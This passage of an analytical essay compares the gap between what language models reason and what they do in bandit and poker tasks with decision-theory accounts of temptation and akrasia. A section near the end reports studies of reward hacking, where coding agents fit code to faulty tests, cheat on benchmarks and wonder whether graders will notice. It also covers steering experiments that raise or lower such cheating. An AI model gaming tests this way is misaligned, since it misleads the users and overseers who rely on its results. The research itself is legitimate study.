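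Schmied and colleagues thus have no model for which they compare knowing with doing both before and after training. Lower regret can't substitute for that comparison, because a model can play better by acting on its conclusions more often, by reaching better conclusions, or by acquiring a better tendency that doesn't depend on them. Only the first of these narrows the gap. *PaperGuide* did make the comparison for its small Qwen model, which acted on its correct reasoning somewhat more often after training but seldom reasoned correctly.

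### Copying an expert

Schmied and colleagues got their best bandit results by training the small model to imitate UCB. They recorded UCB playing 32,000 games, a total of 1.6 million decisions, and trained the model to reproduce them. One version of the data contained only the actions. The other also included the calculations in words. While some buttons were still untried, the text stated this and the action was to press the next one. Models trained on either version had about the same regret as UCB.

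The actions-only model learned to explore well from examples, without writing any reasoning. A model can evidently explore well in this game from habit, without stating a rule and then following it. Cloning an expert may therefore remove the bad behaviour by replacing one trained habit with a more useful one, without repairing the link between reasoning and action.

Such a replacement can break down when the situation changes. In *When Greedy Wins* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained models to write out and follow UCB calculations. One model, trained only on bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1, often miscalculated the scores on bandits with negative payoffs and then didn't follow its own calculations. Fine-tuning seems to have left a gap between what this model calculated and what it did, but the scores it ignored were often wrong, so it didn't always know the right action.

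### Trained agents that earn more and exploit more

Chen and colleagues' main finding complicates the idea that training removes greediness. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models in four ways on five-option bandits and compared them with the original models and with simple algorithms. The prompt summarised how often the agent had chosen each option and that option's average payoff. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 games. The last column counts games in which the agent never chose the best option from step 50 to the end of the game at step 300.

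| Agent | Average reward, first 50 steps | Greedy choices, first 50 steps | Games that gave up the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 48.7% | 0 |
| Imitation of UCB's written calculations | 0.92 | 83.5% | 4 |
| RL on payoffs | 0.81 | 78.3% | 1 |
| RL on regret | 0.84 | 83.7% | 2 |
| RL for matching UCB's choice | 0.92 | 85.4% | 5 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 83.3% | 2 |
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 90.0% | 16 |

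All four kinds of training raised rewards and made the model choose the best-looking option far more often. Chen and colleagues see a risk in this because, within a single game, a trained agent tended to choose the best option either almost always or very rarely, as a greedy rule does. An average over many games hides the games in which the agent rarely chose the best option.

Greedy choices can be correct, though. UCB made them 83.3% of the time, because an agent should settle on the best option once it has explored enough. The untrained model was the least greedy and earned the least. The evidence that training goes too far is also weak, since the agent that most often gave up the best option did so in five games, compared with two for UCB.

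A better reason for concern is the rule that one agent taught itself. Chen and colleagues rewarded it for matching UCB's choice, without showing it how to calculate that choice. In 98% of its reasoning it used a formula close to UCB, with one change:

UCB bonus = C √(ln t / N)

learned bonus = C √(ln(N + 1) / N)

The symbols are the same as before, with C in place of α. UCB's bonus for an option grows while the agent isn't choosing it, so the agent eventually tries it again. The learned bonus stays the same until the agent chooses the option again.

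If an option gave a reward of −0.5 on its only try and C is 0.5, its UCB score is about 0.29 at step 12 and 0.69 at step 300. Under the learned formula, its score stays at about −0.08 for the rest of the game. If another option has a reliable average above zero, the agent never tries the first one again, even if its low reward was bad luck.

The reward encouraged this shortcut because UCB mostly picks the greedy option, and does so more often as a game goes on, so an agent can match most of its choices without learning when to explore. The agent sometimes departed from its own formula, and when it did, it chose the greedy option more than 86% of the time, although frequent arithmetic errors probably caused some of these departures. Training improved the agent's results but left it with a greedy tendency that sometimes overrode the rule it wrote down.

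### Poker, and handing the decision to a program

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the model gets an ordinary prompt in a new conversation. Other remedies work around the tendency without changing it, such as making the model press every button once, or using FLARE, which searches through possible futures on the model's behalf. The two approaches can give similar results. Wang and colleagues report that, on simulated household tasks, an ordinary prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, the same agent with FLARE 77.8%, and a reasoning agent trained with RL 77.4%.

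Dai and colleagues first tried training a model to play poker better. They built about 5,000 examples that paired the choices of CFR+, a program that calculates near-optimal play, with reasoning in the style of a professional player. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward each action according to the program's estimate of how good it was.

The score for how well the model's reasoning matched its action rose from 1.68 to 1.86 out of 2 in Leduc Hold'em, the six-card game. RL without the imitation stage didn't raise it, nor did imitation followed by RL that rewarded only the game's outcome. The improvement is hard to interpret because the team had selected training examples that already did well on the same kind of score.

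After training, the model's actions matched its reasoning more closely, but it was still not a strong player. It lost 34 chips to CFR+ over 100 games, compared with 68.5 before training. Its score for factual accuracy about the game rose only from 0.86 to 1.06 out of 2. Dai and colleagues identify these factual errors as the main remaining problem, since a player that misjudges its cards can follow its reasoning and still lose.

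They then built ToolPoker, a system that gives the model access to a solver. The model queries the solver about its hand, receives a recommended action along with figures such as its chance of winning, and then writes its reasoning and answer. It lost only 3 chips to CFR+ over 100 games. In Limit Texas Hold'em, it won an average of 45 chips against four poker programs, while the model trained without a solver had lost an average of 77.6.

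ToolPoker does train the model, but much of what the model learns is to call the solver and use its answer, so the poker judgment comes from outside the model. The model's reasoning and actions matched almost perfectly, but this is easier to achieve when the recommended action is already in the text, as it was for the models in Wang's experiment that had just written their decision after a tag. Dai and colleagues do not report how the model plays without the solver, so it is unclear whether its own playing tendencies have changed at all.

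## What do decision theorists mean by temptation?

In decision theory, an option is a temptation if an agent would rather not have it available, because the agent would choose it or resisting it would take effort. Temptation requires two conflicting rankings of the options. The agent's ranking beforehand is the ex ante preference, and the ranking that governs the choice when it is made is the ex post preference. Habit differs from temptation because it can make people act against their plans even when what they want hasn't changed. An agent who expects the two rankings to conflict may want to remove options in advance. *Temptation*, a survey of this work by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), calls this a preference for commitment.

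### A plan that the planner won't follow

The modern theory starts with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over time and picks the best schedule. The person foresees every future want and opportunity correctly, so nothing they learn later gives them a reason to change the plan. Strotz found that, in general, the person would still not stick to the schedule if free to reconsider it later.

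The trouble comes from how people discount the future. Strotz might value drinking champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if he also values the champagne more simply because it is closer, his priorities shift as time passes, even though nothing else has changed.

Suppose someone can have a reward worth 10 on one day or a reward worth 15 the day after. Ten days before the first day, they give the two days weights of 0.30 and 0.28, so the rewards are worth 3.0 and 4.2 to them, and they plan to wait. When the first day arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.6, so the rewards are worth 10 and 9, and they take the earlier reward.

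Strotz proved that a person is sure to keep confirming the original plan only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay:

weight after a delay of t = kᵗ

Under this rule, the later day always has k times the weight of the earlier one, however far off they are, so the ranking never flips. Strotz saw no reason to expect people to discount this way naturally. He supposed that most people are born giving extra weight to the near future and learn through their upbringing to plan as if they didn't.

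People who foresee the conflict can respond in two ways. They can precommit, by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz, for example, took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. Alternatively, they can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. People who don't foresee the conflict do neither, and Strotz called them spendthrifts.

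Precommitting is risky, because tastes and opportunities can change in ways nobody foresees. Strotz thought this was why people don't precommit more often, and noted that they will also pay to keep their options open.

### When extra options are worth having

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who want to keep their options open. His agent first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later chooses one item from it. He assumed that the agent always likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu made from the same items, and showed that such an agent behaves as if it is uncertain about its future tastes.

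For example, a diner must choose a restaurant before knowing the weather. Soup will be worth 8 and salad 4 on a cold day, and soup will be worth 2 and salad 10 on a warm day. If cold and warm days are equally likely, a restaurant that serves only soup is worth 5 on average and one that serves only salad is worth 7. One that serves both is worth 9, because the diner can order soup on cold days and salad on warm ones.

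This diner might rank salad above soup in the morning, then order soup if the day turns cold and be glad that it was on the menu. A change of ranking between planning and choosing is therefore not enough for temptation. If the diner already knew which dish would be best, adding a worse one would make no difference. The diner would not pay for a shorter menu in either case.

### A salad, a burger and the cost of resisting

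*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes people who choose in two stages, first which options to have and then which one to take, and who may prefer to have fewer options. In the paper's example, someone thinking about lunch in the morning prefers a vegetarian meal but knows they will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. They might choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the craving, or go somewhere that serves both and resist it.

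Their main assumption about such a person is an axiom called set betweenness:

if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A is at least as good as A and B combined, and the combined menu is at least as good as B

It rests on two assumptions about temptation. An option that the agent doesn't choose can't make the agent better off, and only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm. Suppose the agent would choose a dish in A from the combined menu, while the most tempting dish is in B. Menu A offers the same dish without that temptation, so it is at least as good as the combined menu. The combined menu is at least as good as B, because it includes whatever the agent would choose from B and is no more tempting than B.

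The other three axioms are adapted from the standard theory of choice under risk. The agent can rank all menus consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't change their order. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when a formula of this form gives the value of every menu A:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

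The function u gives an option's value when it is the only one on the menu, so it captures the ranking the agent would commit to in advance. The function v measures how tempting the option is at the moment of choice. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two. If that option is x, the formula becomes

U(A) = u(x) − [max over y in A of v(y) − v(x)]

The part in brackets is the cost of self-control, which is how much more tempting the most tempting option is than the one chosen.

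Suppose salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 3. When both are on the menu, the diner orders salad, because its u + v is 10 and the burger's is 9. Resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 3, from 10 to 7. If the burger's v is 5 instead, its u + v is 11 and the diner orders it. Ordering the most tempting dish takes no self-control, so the menu is worth 6 (11 − 5), the same as a menu with only the burger.

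| Menu | Value if the burger's v is 3 | Value if the burger's v is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | 7 (orders salad) | 6 (orders burger) |
| Burger only | 6 | 6 |

The diner resists the burger until its pull, v, exceeds 4, which is how much more the diner values the salad than the burger in advance (10 − 6). As v rises from 0 to 4, the value of the full menu falls from 10 to 6. Above 4, the menu's value stays at 6 because the diner no longer resists.

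Comparing menus can also show how tempting a dish is even when the diner never orders it. Suppose fries have u = 5 and v = 2. A menu of salad and fries is worth 8, one more than a menu of salad and burger, although the diner eats salad in both cases. The difference of 1 is how much more tempting the burger is than the fries.

### What changes if the later self simply decides

In Strotz's model, people cannot resist temptation. Applied to menus, the model assumes that a later self picks the option with the highest v, while the earlier self judges the result by u. The burger has a v of 3 and the salad a v of 0, so the later self orders the burger and the full menu is worth 6, compared with 7 under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The menu would still be worth 6 in Strotz's model if the burger's v were only 0.1. If the two dishes tie on v, the usual convention is that the later self picks the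 one the earlier self prefers, so the menu's value drops from 10 to 6 as soon as the burger becomes even slightly more tempting than the salad.

The two models also differ on who would give something up for a shorter menu. Strotz's planner gains from removing an option only if the later self would have taken it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would give up as much as 3 to have the burger taken off the menu, even though the diner wouldn't eat it either way. When resisting is so hard that their agent always gives in, the two models predict the same behaviour.

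Even then, they differ on whether removing the burger is good for the diner. Strotz called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. Removing the burger helps the morning self but frustrates the lunchtime self, and he saw no neutral way to weigh one against the other. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the diner as a single agent with one fixed set of preferences over both menus and meals. This diner is worse off eating salad from a menu that includes a burger than from one that offers only salad, so removing the burger is good for the diner.

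In their model, an agent can also be tempted and still act as planned. When the burger's v is 3, the diner orders salad because u + v ranks it first, as the morning ranking did. Only v ranks the burger higher, and it affects the diner by making the burger unpleasant to resist.

### Uncertain temptations, and several at once

People often don't know how strong a temptation will be. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, studied a version of Strotz's model in which the later self's ranking is random. They proved that every agent who fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has a counterpart in this random model who ranks all menus the same way. In the lunch example with a v of 3, the matching diner never struggles but orders the burger with probability 3/4. The full menu is again worth 7 (1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 6). We can't distinguish these two diners by their choices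 between restaurants, but we can by their orders, because one always eats salad and the other usually eats the burger.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness is too strict. A dieter who wants broccoli may find chocolate cake and crisps together harder to face than either alone, perhaps because it is uncertain whether the craving will be for something sweet or something salty. In one of their numerical examples, broccoli alone is worth 3, broccoli with either snack 1.5, and broccoli with both 0. Set betweenness rules this out, because the menu with both snacks is worse than each of the two menus that combine to make it. They replace the axiom with two others:

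- For every menu, the agent would be at least as happy to commit to some single item on it. Flexibility therefore has no value, unlike for the diner who doesn't know the weather.
- If adding an option improves a menu, the agent must sometimes choose that option. If the option is worse in advance than the best item on the menu, the agent would strictly prefer to commit to the best item. (The formal axiom also covers options that come arbitrarily close to improving the menu.)

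The second axiom allows for useful compromises. If a dieter can't keep ice cream off the menu, adding frozen yogurt may help, because it is a less fattening way to give in. But a dieter who sometimes eats the yogurt would still have been better off with only broccoli available.

### Other reasons to want a shorter menu

The main objection to this approach is that people may want fewer options for reasons unrelated to temptation. A diner who always wants salad and feels no pull from the burger might still find a longer menu tiring to read. If that effort lowers the longer menu's value by 3, the three menus in the lunch example are worth 10, 7 and 6, as they are for the diner who resists. Someone else might expect to regret the dish they turned down, or to order the burger by mistake when they see it. Dekel and colleagues accept the point, and write that such behaviour can't prove the agent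 was tempted.

One reply is to compare more menus. If a menu with only salad gains plain rice, with u = 6 and v = 0, the tempted diner loses nothing, because rice doesn't tempt them, while the diner who dislikes reading menus loses 3 again. The set betweenness axiom is another way to check. If salad and soup are each worth 10 alone, the axiom requires a menu with both to be worth 10 too. The diner who dislikes reading menus values it at 7, which violates the axiom.

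This second check depends on the strict axiom. The looser axioms of Dekel and colleagues allow the 7, because each dish could tempt the diner away from the other and leave a loss whichever one the diner orders. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may really be regret. They also discuss a narrower model in which giving in brings no such loss, which would rule out the 7. But people may feel guilty after giving in, or struggle for a while first, so the narrower model could leave out real temptation. Looser axioms let the theory describe more kinds of temptation but make temptation harder to distinguish from other motives.

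Another reply is to observe both which menu the agent chooses and what it then chooses from that menu. Dekel and Lipman showed that this distinguishes an agent who resists temptation with effort from one who sometimes gives in. It is less useful for distinguishing temptation from mistakes, because a diner who orders the burger by accident three times in four would make the same choices as one who gives in three times in four.

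Choices between menus can also fail to reveal temptation. Someone who is already hungry when picking a restaurant may choose the one with burgers, and so show no wish for a shorter menu. Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, models agents who are tempted by menus as well as by the items on them. He proposes having agents choose well before the consequences arrive, on the hypothesis that this separates what they think they should choose from what tempts them. A choice of restaurant for next month may therefore be better evidence of what someone thinks they should choose than a choice for today.

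### What a case of temptation has to include

These models differ on whether agents can resist and whether they know what will tempt them, but they support three conditions for saying that option y tempts an agent away from option x:

1. Before the moment of choice, the agent ranks x above y.
2. At the moment of choice, a ranking that puts y above x affects the agent, either by deciding the choice or by making x costly to choose.
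3. By the agent's earlier ranking, a menu with both x and y is worse than one with only x.

The third condition separates temptation from a welcome change of mind. A diner who ranks salad first in the morning but orders soup because the day is cold meets the first two conditions, but adding soup made the menu more valuable to the diner. A tempted agent who foresees the problem will want the shorter menu. An agent who doesn't foresee it, like Strotz's spendthrift, won't ask for the shorter menu, but the longer one still leads to a worse result by the agent's own earlier ranking.

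Dekel and Lipman's formal test for temptation in an agent's preferences uses only the first and third conditions. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the second follows from these two because, in its formula, y can lower the menu's value only if v(y) is greater than v(x). Outside the model, the second condition needs separate evidence, because an agent can meet the other two without it. The diner who is tired of reading menus and the one who orders by mistake both rank salad above the burger and do worse when the burger is added, but neither ever ranks the burger first.

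## Does the gap meet the conditions for temptation?

No study has shown that the knowing-doing gap in bandits, poker or tool use is a form of temptation. A few cases suggest that the model ranked the right action first and then chose another. The evidence that a different ranking determined the choice also fits more ordinary explanations, and nobody has tested whether a model would choose to have fewer options. Cases where a model cheats on a task while identifying its behaviour as cheating are closer to temptation.

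### Did the model rank the right action first?

Temptation requires that the agent itself ranked the better action first. In the bandit test, the ranking came from the prompt, because Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to calculate UCB scores. In the one response they print in full, Gemma put off trying the untried buttons even though they had the top scores. That doesn't show Gemma preferred those buttons, just as writing out a diet at a doctor's request and deciding to start next week doesn't show that a person ever preferred the diet. The same doubt applies to Claude Haiku 4.5, which restated a poker rule because its instructions required it.

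A written conclusion is better evidence of how the model itself ranked its options before acting, but models seldom act against one. In Wang's poker games, Haiku's action almost never contradicted its tagged decision.

The ranking could also flip earlier, during the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly made their grid agent answer before it had finished reasoning. The chance that its preferred move changed from one check to the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. If the last tenth contains eight checks and the changes are independent, about one decision in seven still switches there at least once. But the agent usually switched several times before settling, so it is hard to say which of its earlier rankings was the plan.

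Questioning the agent in a separate conversation, as in the NetHack quiz, is closer to what decision theorists have in mind, because they ask the diner in the morning, not during the meal. But the quiz covered facts and good play, not what the agent would choose in a given position. An agent can know that rotten food is dangerous and still prefer eating it to starving.

A few decisions therefore meet the first condition. For most of the reported gap, it is unclear whether the model ever ranked the other action first.

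### Did a rival ranking decide the act?

These mistakes mostly follow a pattern, which random mistakes should not. When Gemma went against its scores, it mostly pressed the best familiar button, and nearly all of Haiku's departures from the poker rule were cautious. Rewording the prompt didn't remove Gemma's tendency to press familiar buttons, or GPT-4's tendency to choose its preferred option in the Battle of the Sexes.

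Wang's stricter instruction also weakened the pattern by halving Haiku's misapplications, though nearly all the remaining ones were still cautious. A tempted agent might behave like this. A dieter who gets a stern reminder may lapse less often, but the remaining lapses still involve foods like cake.

But a mistaken belief can also make every error go in the same direction. Wang's rule left little room for bold errors anyway. Clearer instructions would also help a model that had misread the rule or taken it as advice. And Gemma's reluctance shrank when the options had numbers instead of colours, which a preference for familiar payoffs wouldn't explain.

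The pull does little harm once Gemma has pressed every button. If Gemma really preferred the most rewarding button it knew, that preference should last all game and keep it from checking whether another button's poor results were just bad luck. But making Gemma press every button once at the start lowered its regret a great deal. This is only suggestive, because a purely greedy agent can also do well after trying every button.

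It is also unclear what would make the ranking flip. In Strotz's theory, it flips because the earlier reward has come closer. In the button game, every payoff arrives right after the press, so red's payoff is no closer when the model outputs "red" than when it was reasoning about yellow. The plan and the act are seconds apart in one output, and only the text has changed in between. A person can be tempted within seconds when something new appears, such as a dessert cart in a restaurant, but nobody has found an equivalent in the button game.

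These experiments leave room for a rival ranking but don't require one, so the second condition is unproven.

### Would the model be better off with fewer options?

Without the familiar buttons, Gemma would have had to press one of the buttons it had scored highest, as happened in the forced first round. In that limited sense the gap meets the third condition, but so does any error that removing options would prevent, including a slip.

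Decision theorists look at how the agent itself ranks the menus, not just at whether the shorter one leads to a better result. No study of bandits, poker or tool use has let a model choose between menus. Cheng and colleagues had a program block unnecessary tool calls, but didn't test whether the model would have chosen the restriction.

### Why a habit term can fit any choice

One could write the gap into Gul and Pesendorfer's formula without considering menus. The model would take the action with the highest u + v, where u is the action's value for the task and v is the strength of the trained habit. It would press red against its own scores when red's advantage in v outweighed its disadvantage in u.

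This explains nothing by itself, because u + v can fit every possible pattern of choice. If some score w reproduces everything an agent chooses, then any u fits those choices when v = w − u. For example, if w is 3 for red and 1 for yellow, the agent presses red, and at least three accounts fit. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns of the table apply Gul and Pesendorfer's formula to each account.

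| Account of the press | u (red, yellow) | v (red, yellow) | Red only | Yellow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers red and nothing tempts it | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| It prefers yellow and gives in to red | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It prefers red and resists yellow | 4, 0 | −1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

All three agents press red every time, so we can't tell them apart by watching which button they press. They differ only in how they value the menus. The first is content with both buttons, the second would like red taken away, and the third would like yellow taken away.

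Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the problem by inferring v from how much a menu's value changes when its tempting item changes. A habit term helps explain the gap only if it also changes how the agent values menus, because otherwise saying that the habit was stronger just restates that the model pressed red.

### A worked example with a penalty for leaving old habits

One common training objective contains both a goal and a habit, and it assigns a value to every menu. The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result.

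When developers fine-tune a model with RL, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Schmied and colleagues used such a penalty. In its simplest form, training maximises

average reward − β × Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / p(x))

Here π(x) is the probability that the trained agent takes action x, p(x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent acts exactly as the starting model did. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward. Putting this policy back into the objective gives the most that the agent can get from menu A:

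U(A) = β ln Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β), summed over x in A

Suppose β is 1, exploring has a reward of 1, and the greedy act has a reward of 0, but the starting model explored only 20% of the time. The sum is 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.344, so the menu with both actions is worth ln 1.344, or about 0.30. The agent explores with probability 0.544/1.344, or about 40%. At temperature zero, it never explores, because the greedy act is more probable.

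The value of the shorter menus depends on whether, when an option is removed, the remaining probabilities in p are rescaled to add up to 1 or left as they were.

| Menu | Value if p is rescaled | Value if p is left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| Explore and greedy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Greedy only | 0.00 | −0.22 |

With rescaling, the gap looks like temptation because the agent earns more from exploring, often chooses the greedy act anyway, and would gain 0.70 if someone removed the greedy act. Without rescaling, every extra option adds a positive term to the sum, so the agent has no reason to want a shorter menu.

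The two columns correspond to two ways of removing a button. If a researcher deletes the greedy button from the prompt, the starting model rescales its probabilities over the remaining buttons. If the prompt stays the same and the harness only blocks the greedy button, the agent still incurs a penalty for departing from its old habit. That penalty is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, which is larger than the reward from exploring.

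The same split appears in economics. *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents who choose with probabilities of this kind. In the standard version of the model, the agent always welcomes another option. In other versions, the agent is "choice averse" and prefers to remove options whose value falls below a threshold.

Even with rescaling, the agent doesn't always satisfy Gul and Pesendorfer's set betweenness axiom, which says that the value of a combined menu lies between the values of the two menus that form it. The axiom holds when the two menus share no option, as in the table, but can fail when they overlap. Suppose there are two exploring buttons, each worth 1, and a greedy button worth 0, and the starting model pressed all three equally often. A menu with the greedy button and either exploring button is worth 0.62. The combined menu of all three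 buttons is worth 0.76, more than either menu alone, because the greedy button has a third of the starting probability instead of half.

That failure doesn't rule out temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves note that random temptation can break the axiom, which Dekel and colleagues consider too strict in general.

More seriously, the formula describes a training objective, which the trained model need not have. The developers' program subtracts the penalty while it adjusts the weights, but the finished model can press a button without calculating the penalty or comparing menus. It may explore 40% of the time only because training left it with those probabilities, and have no preference about which buttons are on the list.

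### Models that recognise their own cheating

Some agents raise their score by means they can tell the user wouldn't want, which is called reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in more than 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026). The models showed awareness that this went against users' intentions. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent rerun of one of the engineering tasks, speeding up a fine-tuning script. OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten attempts, and wrote in one message that "real training is unnecessary for scoring".

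Newer models still do this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared models' answers to questions about shortcuts with their behaviour. They first gave the models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 of its dilemmas. The models then worked on 20 small coding tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function for recognising palindromes had to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and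 not to edit the tests, but also that the task would count as accepted when every test passed.

GPT-5.6 fitted its code to the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts, and nearly always reported the contradiction. In the 467 cheating attempts across all models, the models acknowledged the conflict in their reasoning 97% of the time, called their own approach a hack or cheating 34% of the time, and considered whether anyone would notice 35% of the time.

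Ozer and Nti tested the models for impatience, the source of temptation in Strotz's theory, though they don't claim that the models feel temptation. Each model made 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure multiplied the rate at which the models discounted future rewards by 2.8 in a fresh conversation, and by 12.6 when it followed the model's first set of answers. In the second case, the models seem to have taken the repeated question as a request for different answers. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, which cheated in 86% and 69% of their attempts, became no more impatient in the fresh conversation, so impatience is unlikely to explain their cheating.

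Repeated failure is a better candidate. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. Task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activations over the ten turns before a cheat. It barely rose in runs without cheating.

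Subtracting a moderate amount of this direction cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39% of runs. Adding it on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. At these strengths, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. Subtracting the direction made it try honest fixes for longer, and adding it made it give up on them sooner. The edits changed Qwen's behaviour without removing the relevant knowledge, which no experiment on the bandit gap has done.

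### How cheating compares with the bandit gap

The evidence for an earlier ranking is somewhat better than in the bandit case, because GPT-5.6 gave answers in advance about what it would choose, whereas Gemma only filled in a formula. But the dilemmas were different from the coding tasks. Knowing what a user wants is also different from wanting it, so acting against a user's known wishes isn't enough to show temptation.

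Many agents also seem to have thought the shortcut was acceptable. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, examined 681 runs in which agents cheated. The agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy in 43% of these runs, and explicitly questioned the method in only about 17%.

Ozer and Nti's own follow-up provides similar evidence. They told seven models that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, and none of them cheated in 280 attempts. A strong temptation should sometimes survive a reminder, so the agents that cheated without one may instead have been deciding which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, had called the tests "the source of truth". But the reminder also made an honest failure acceptable, so it may have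 removed the reward for cheating rather than cleared up a misunderstanding. In the independent rerun of METR's harder tasks, changes to the prompt barely reduced cheating. Cheating therefore only partly meets the first condition, as does the bandit gap.

The main difference is in the second condition, because cheating serves a recognisable rival goal, passing the tests. An agent that wonders whether the grader will notice is cheating deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that models acknowledge the rules of a game before breaking them, and that a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again. The steering results suggest that the balance between the two goals can shift while the model's understanding of the facts stays the same.

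Even for cheating, the internal evidence is incomplete. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used doses about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. In Qwen, 73% of honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating. Task badness fell steeply in Qwen after a cheat, but this is weak evidence of relief, because a measure of how badly a task is going should fall when the tests start to pass. Still, cheating probably meets the second condition in some models, and the bandit gap has nothing comparable.

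Neither case meets the third condition in the decision theorists' sense. Closing off shortcuts changes what agents do, and *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which doing so reduced exploits by 87.7%. But the researchers chose to close them, and none of these studies let an agent choose between a test file it could edit and a locked one.

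## If the gap is not temptation, what is it?

Most of the reported gap in bandits and poker looks like a failed inference, in which the model had the facts and the rule but did not draw the conclusion they supported. Other candidates include akrasia, a broken resolution, a slip and a mistake triggered by a cue. These explanations differ in where the error occurs, and therefore in what would prevent it. A model may also sometimes be right to depart from its reasoning.

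### Akrasia

Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson held that an agent acts this way when it does x intentionally, believes it could do y instead, and judges that y would be better, all things considered.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* calls this overall verdict the agent's "better judgment". Judging that y is healthier or cheaper is not enough, so someone who thinks salad is healthier but a burger is better overall isn't akratic for ordering the burger. The act must also be intentional, so a parent who decides to leave the light off while checking on a baby, then sneezes and hits the switch, isn't akratic either. That example comes from a note in the same encyclopedia.

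Davidson was trying to solve a puzzle about three claims that all seem true:

1. If people want to do x more than y, and intentionally do one of them while believing they could do either, they do x.
2. If people judge x better than y, they want to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes act against their judgment of what is best.

The first two seem to rule out the third. Davidson's answer was that "judgment" means different things in the second and third claims. A conditional judgment is that y is better in light of all the reasons considered. An all-out judgment is simply that y is better, and only this kind determines what the agent wants. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who eats a cake because it is delicious, even though its effect on her health is a stronger reason not to. She has judged that, given all her reasons, she should leave the cake, but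 she bases her all-out judgment on its taste alone and acts on that. *Davidson on Actions* (Li, 2014) describes such an agent as failing to move from the conditional judgment to the matching all-out one.

If models were akratic in this way, their reasoning would often contradict itself, but their actions would match their final conclusions. That is roughly what happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied Wang's poker rule, and when Gemma gave the untried buttons infinite scores but concluded that it should press green.

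But the formula and the rule came from the models' prompts, so it isn't clear that either model judged another act to be better, all things considered. Haiku also cited the number of opponents as a reason not to raise. If it concluded overall that it shouldn't raise, it acted on its better judgment.

According to Tenenbaum, critics of Davidson such as Pears and Bratman allow that akrasia can include acting against even an all-out judgment. An agent that concludes "yellow" and then outputs "red" might be doing this. In Wang's tagged decisions, though, no model showed this kind of mismatch more than 1.8% of the time.

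Coding agents that cheat are a better match for akrasia, because they act deliberately and sometimes call what they are doing a hack. But an agent can call its solution a hack and still judge it the best option if it thinks passing the tests matters most.

### Giving up a resolution

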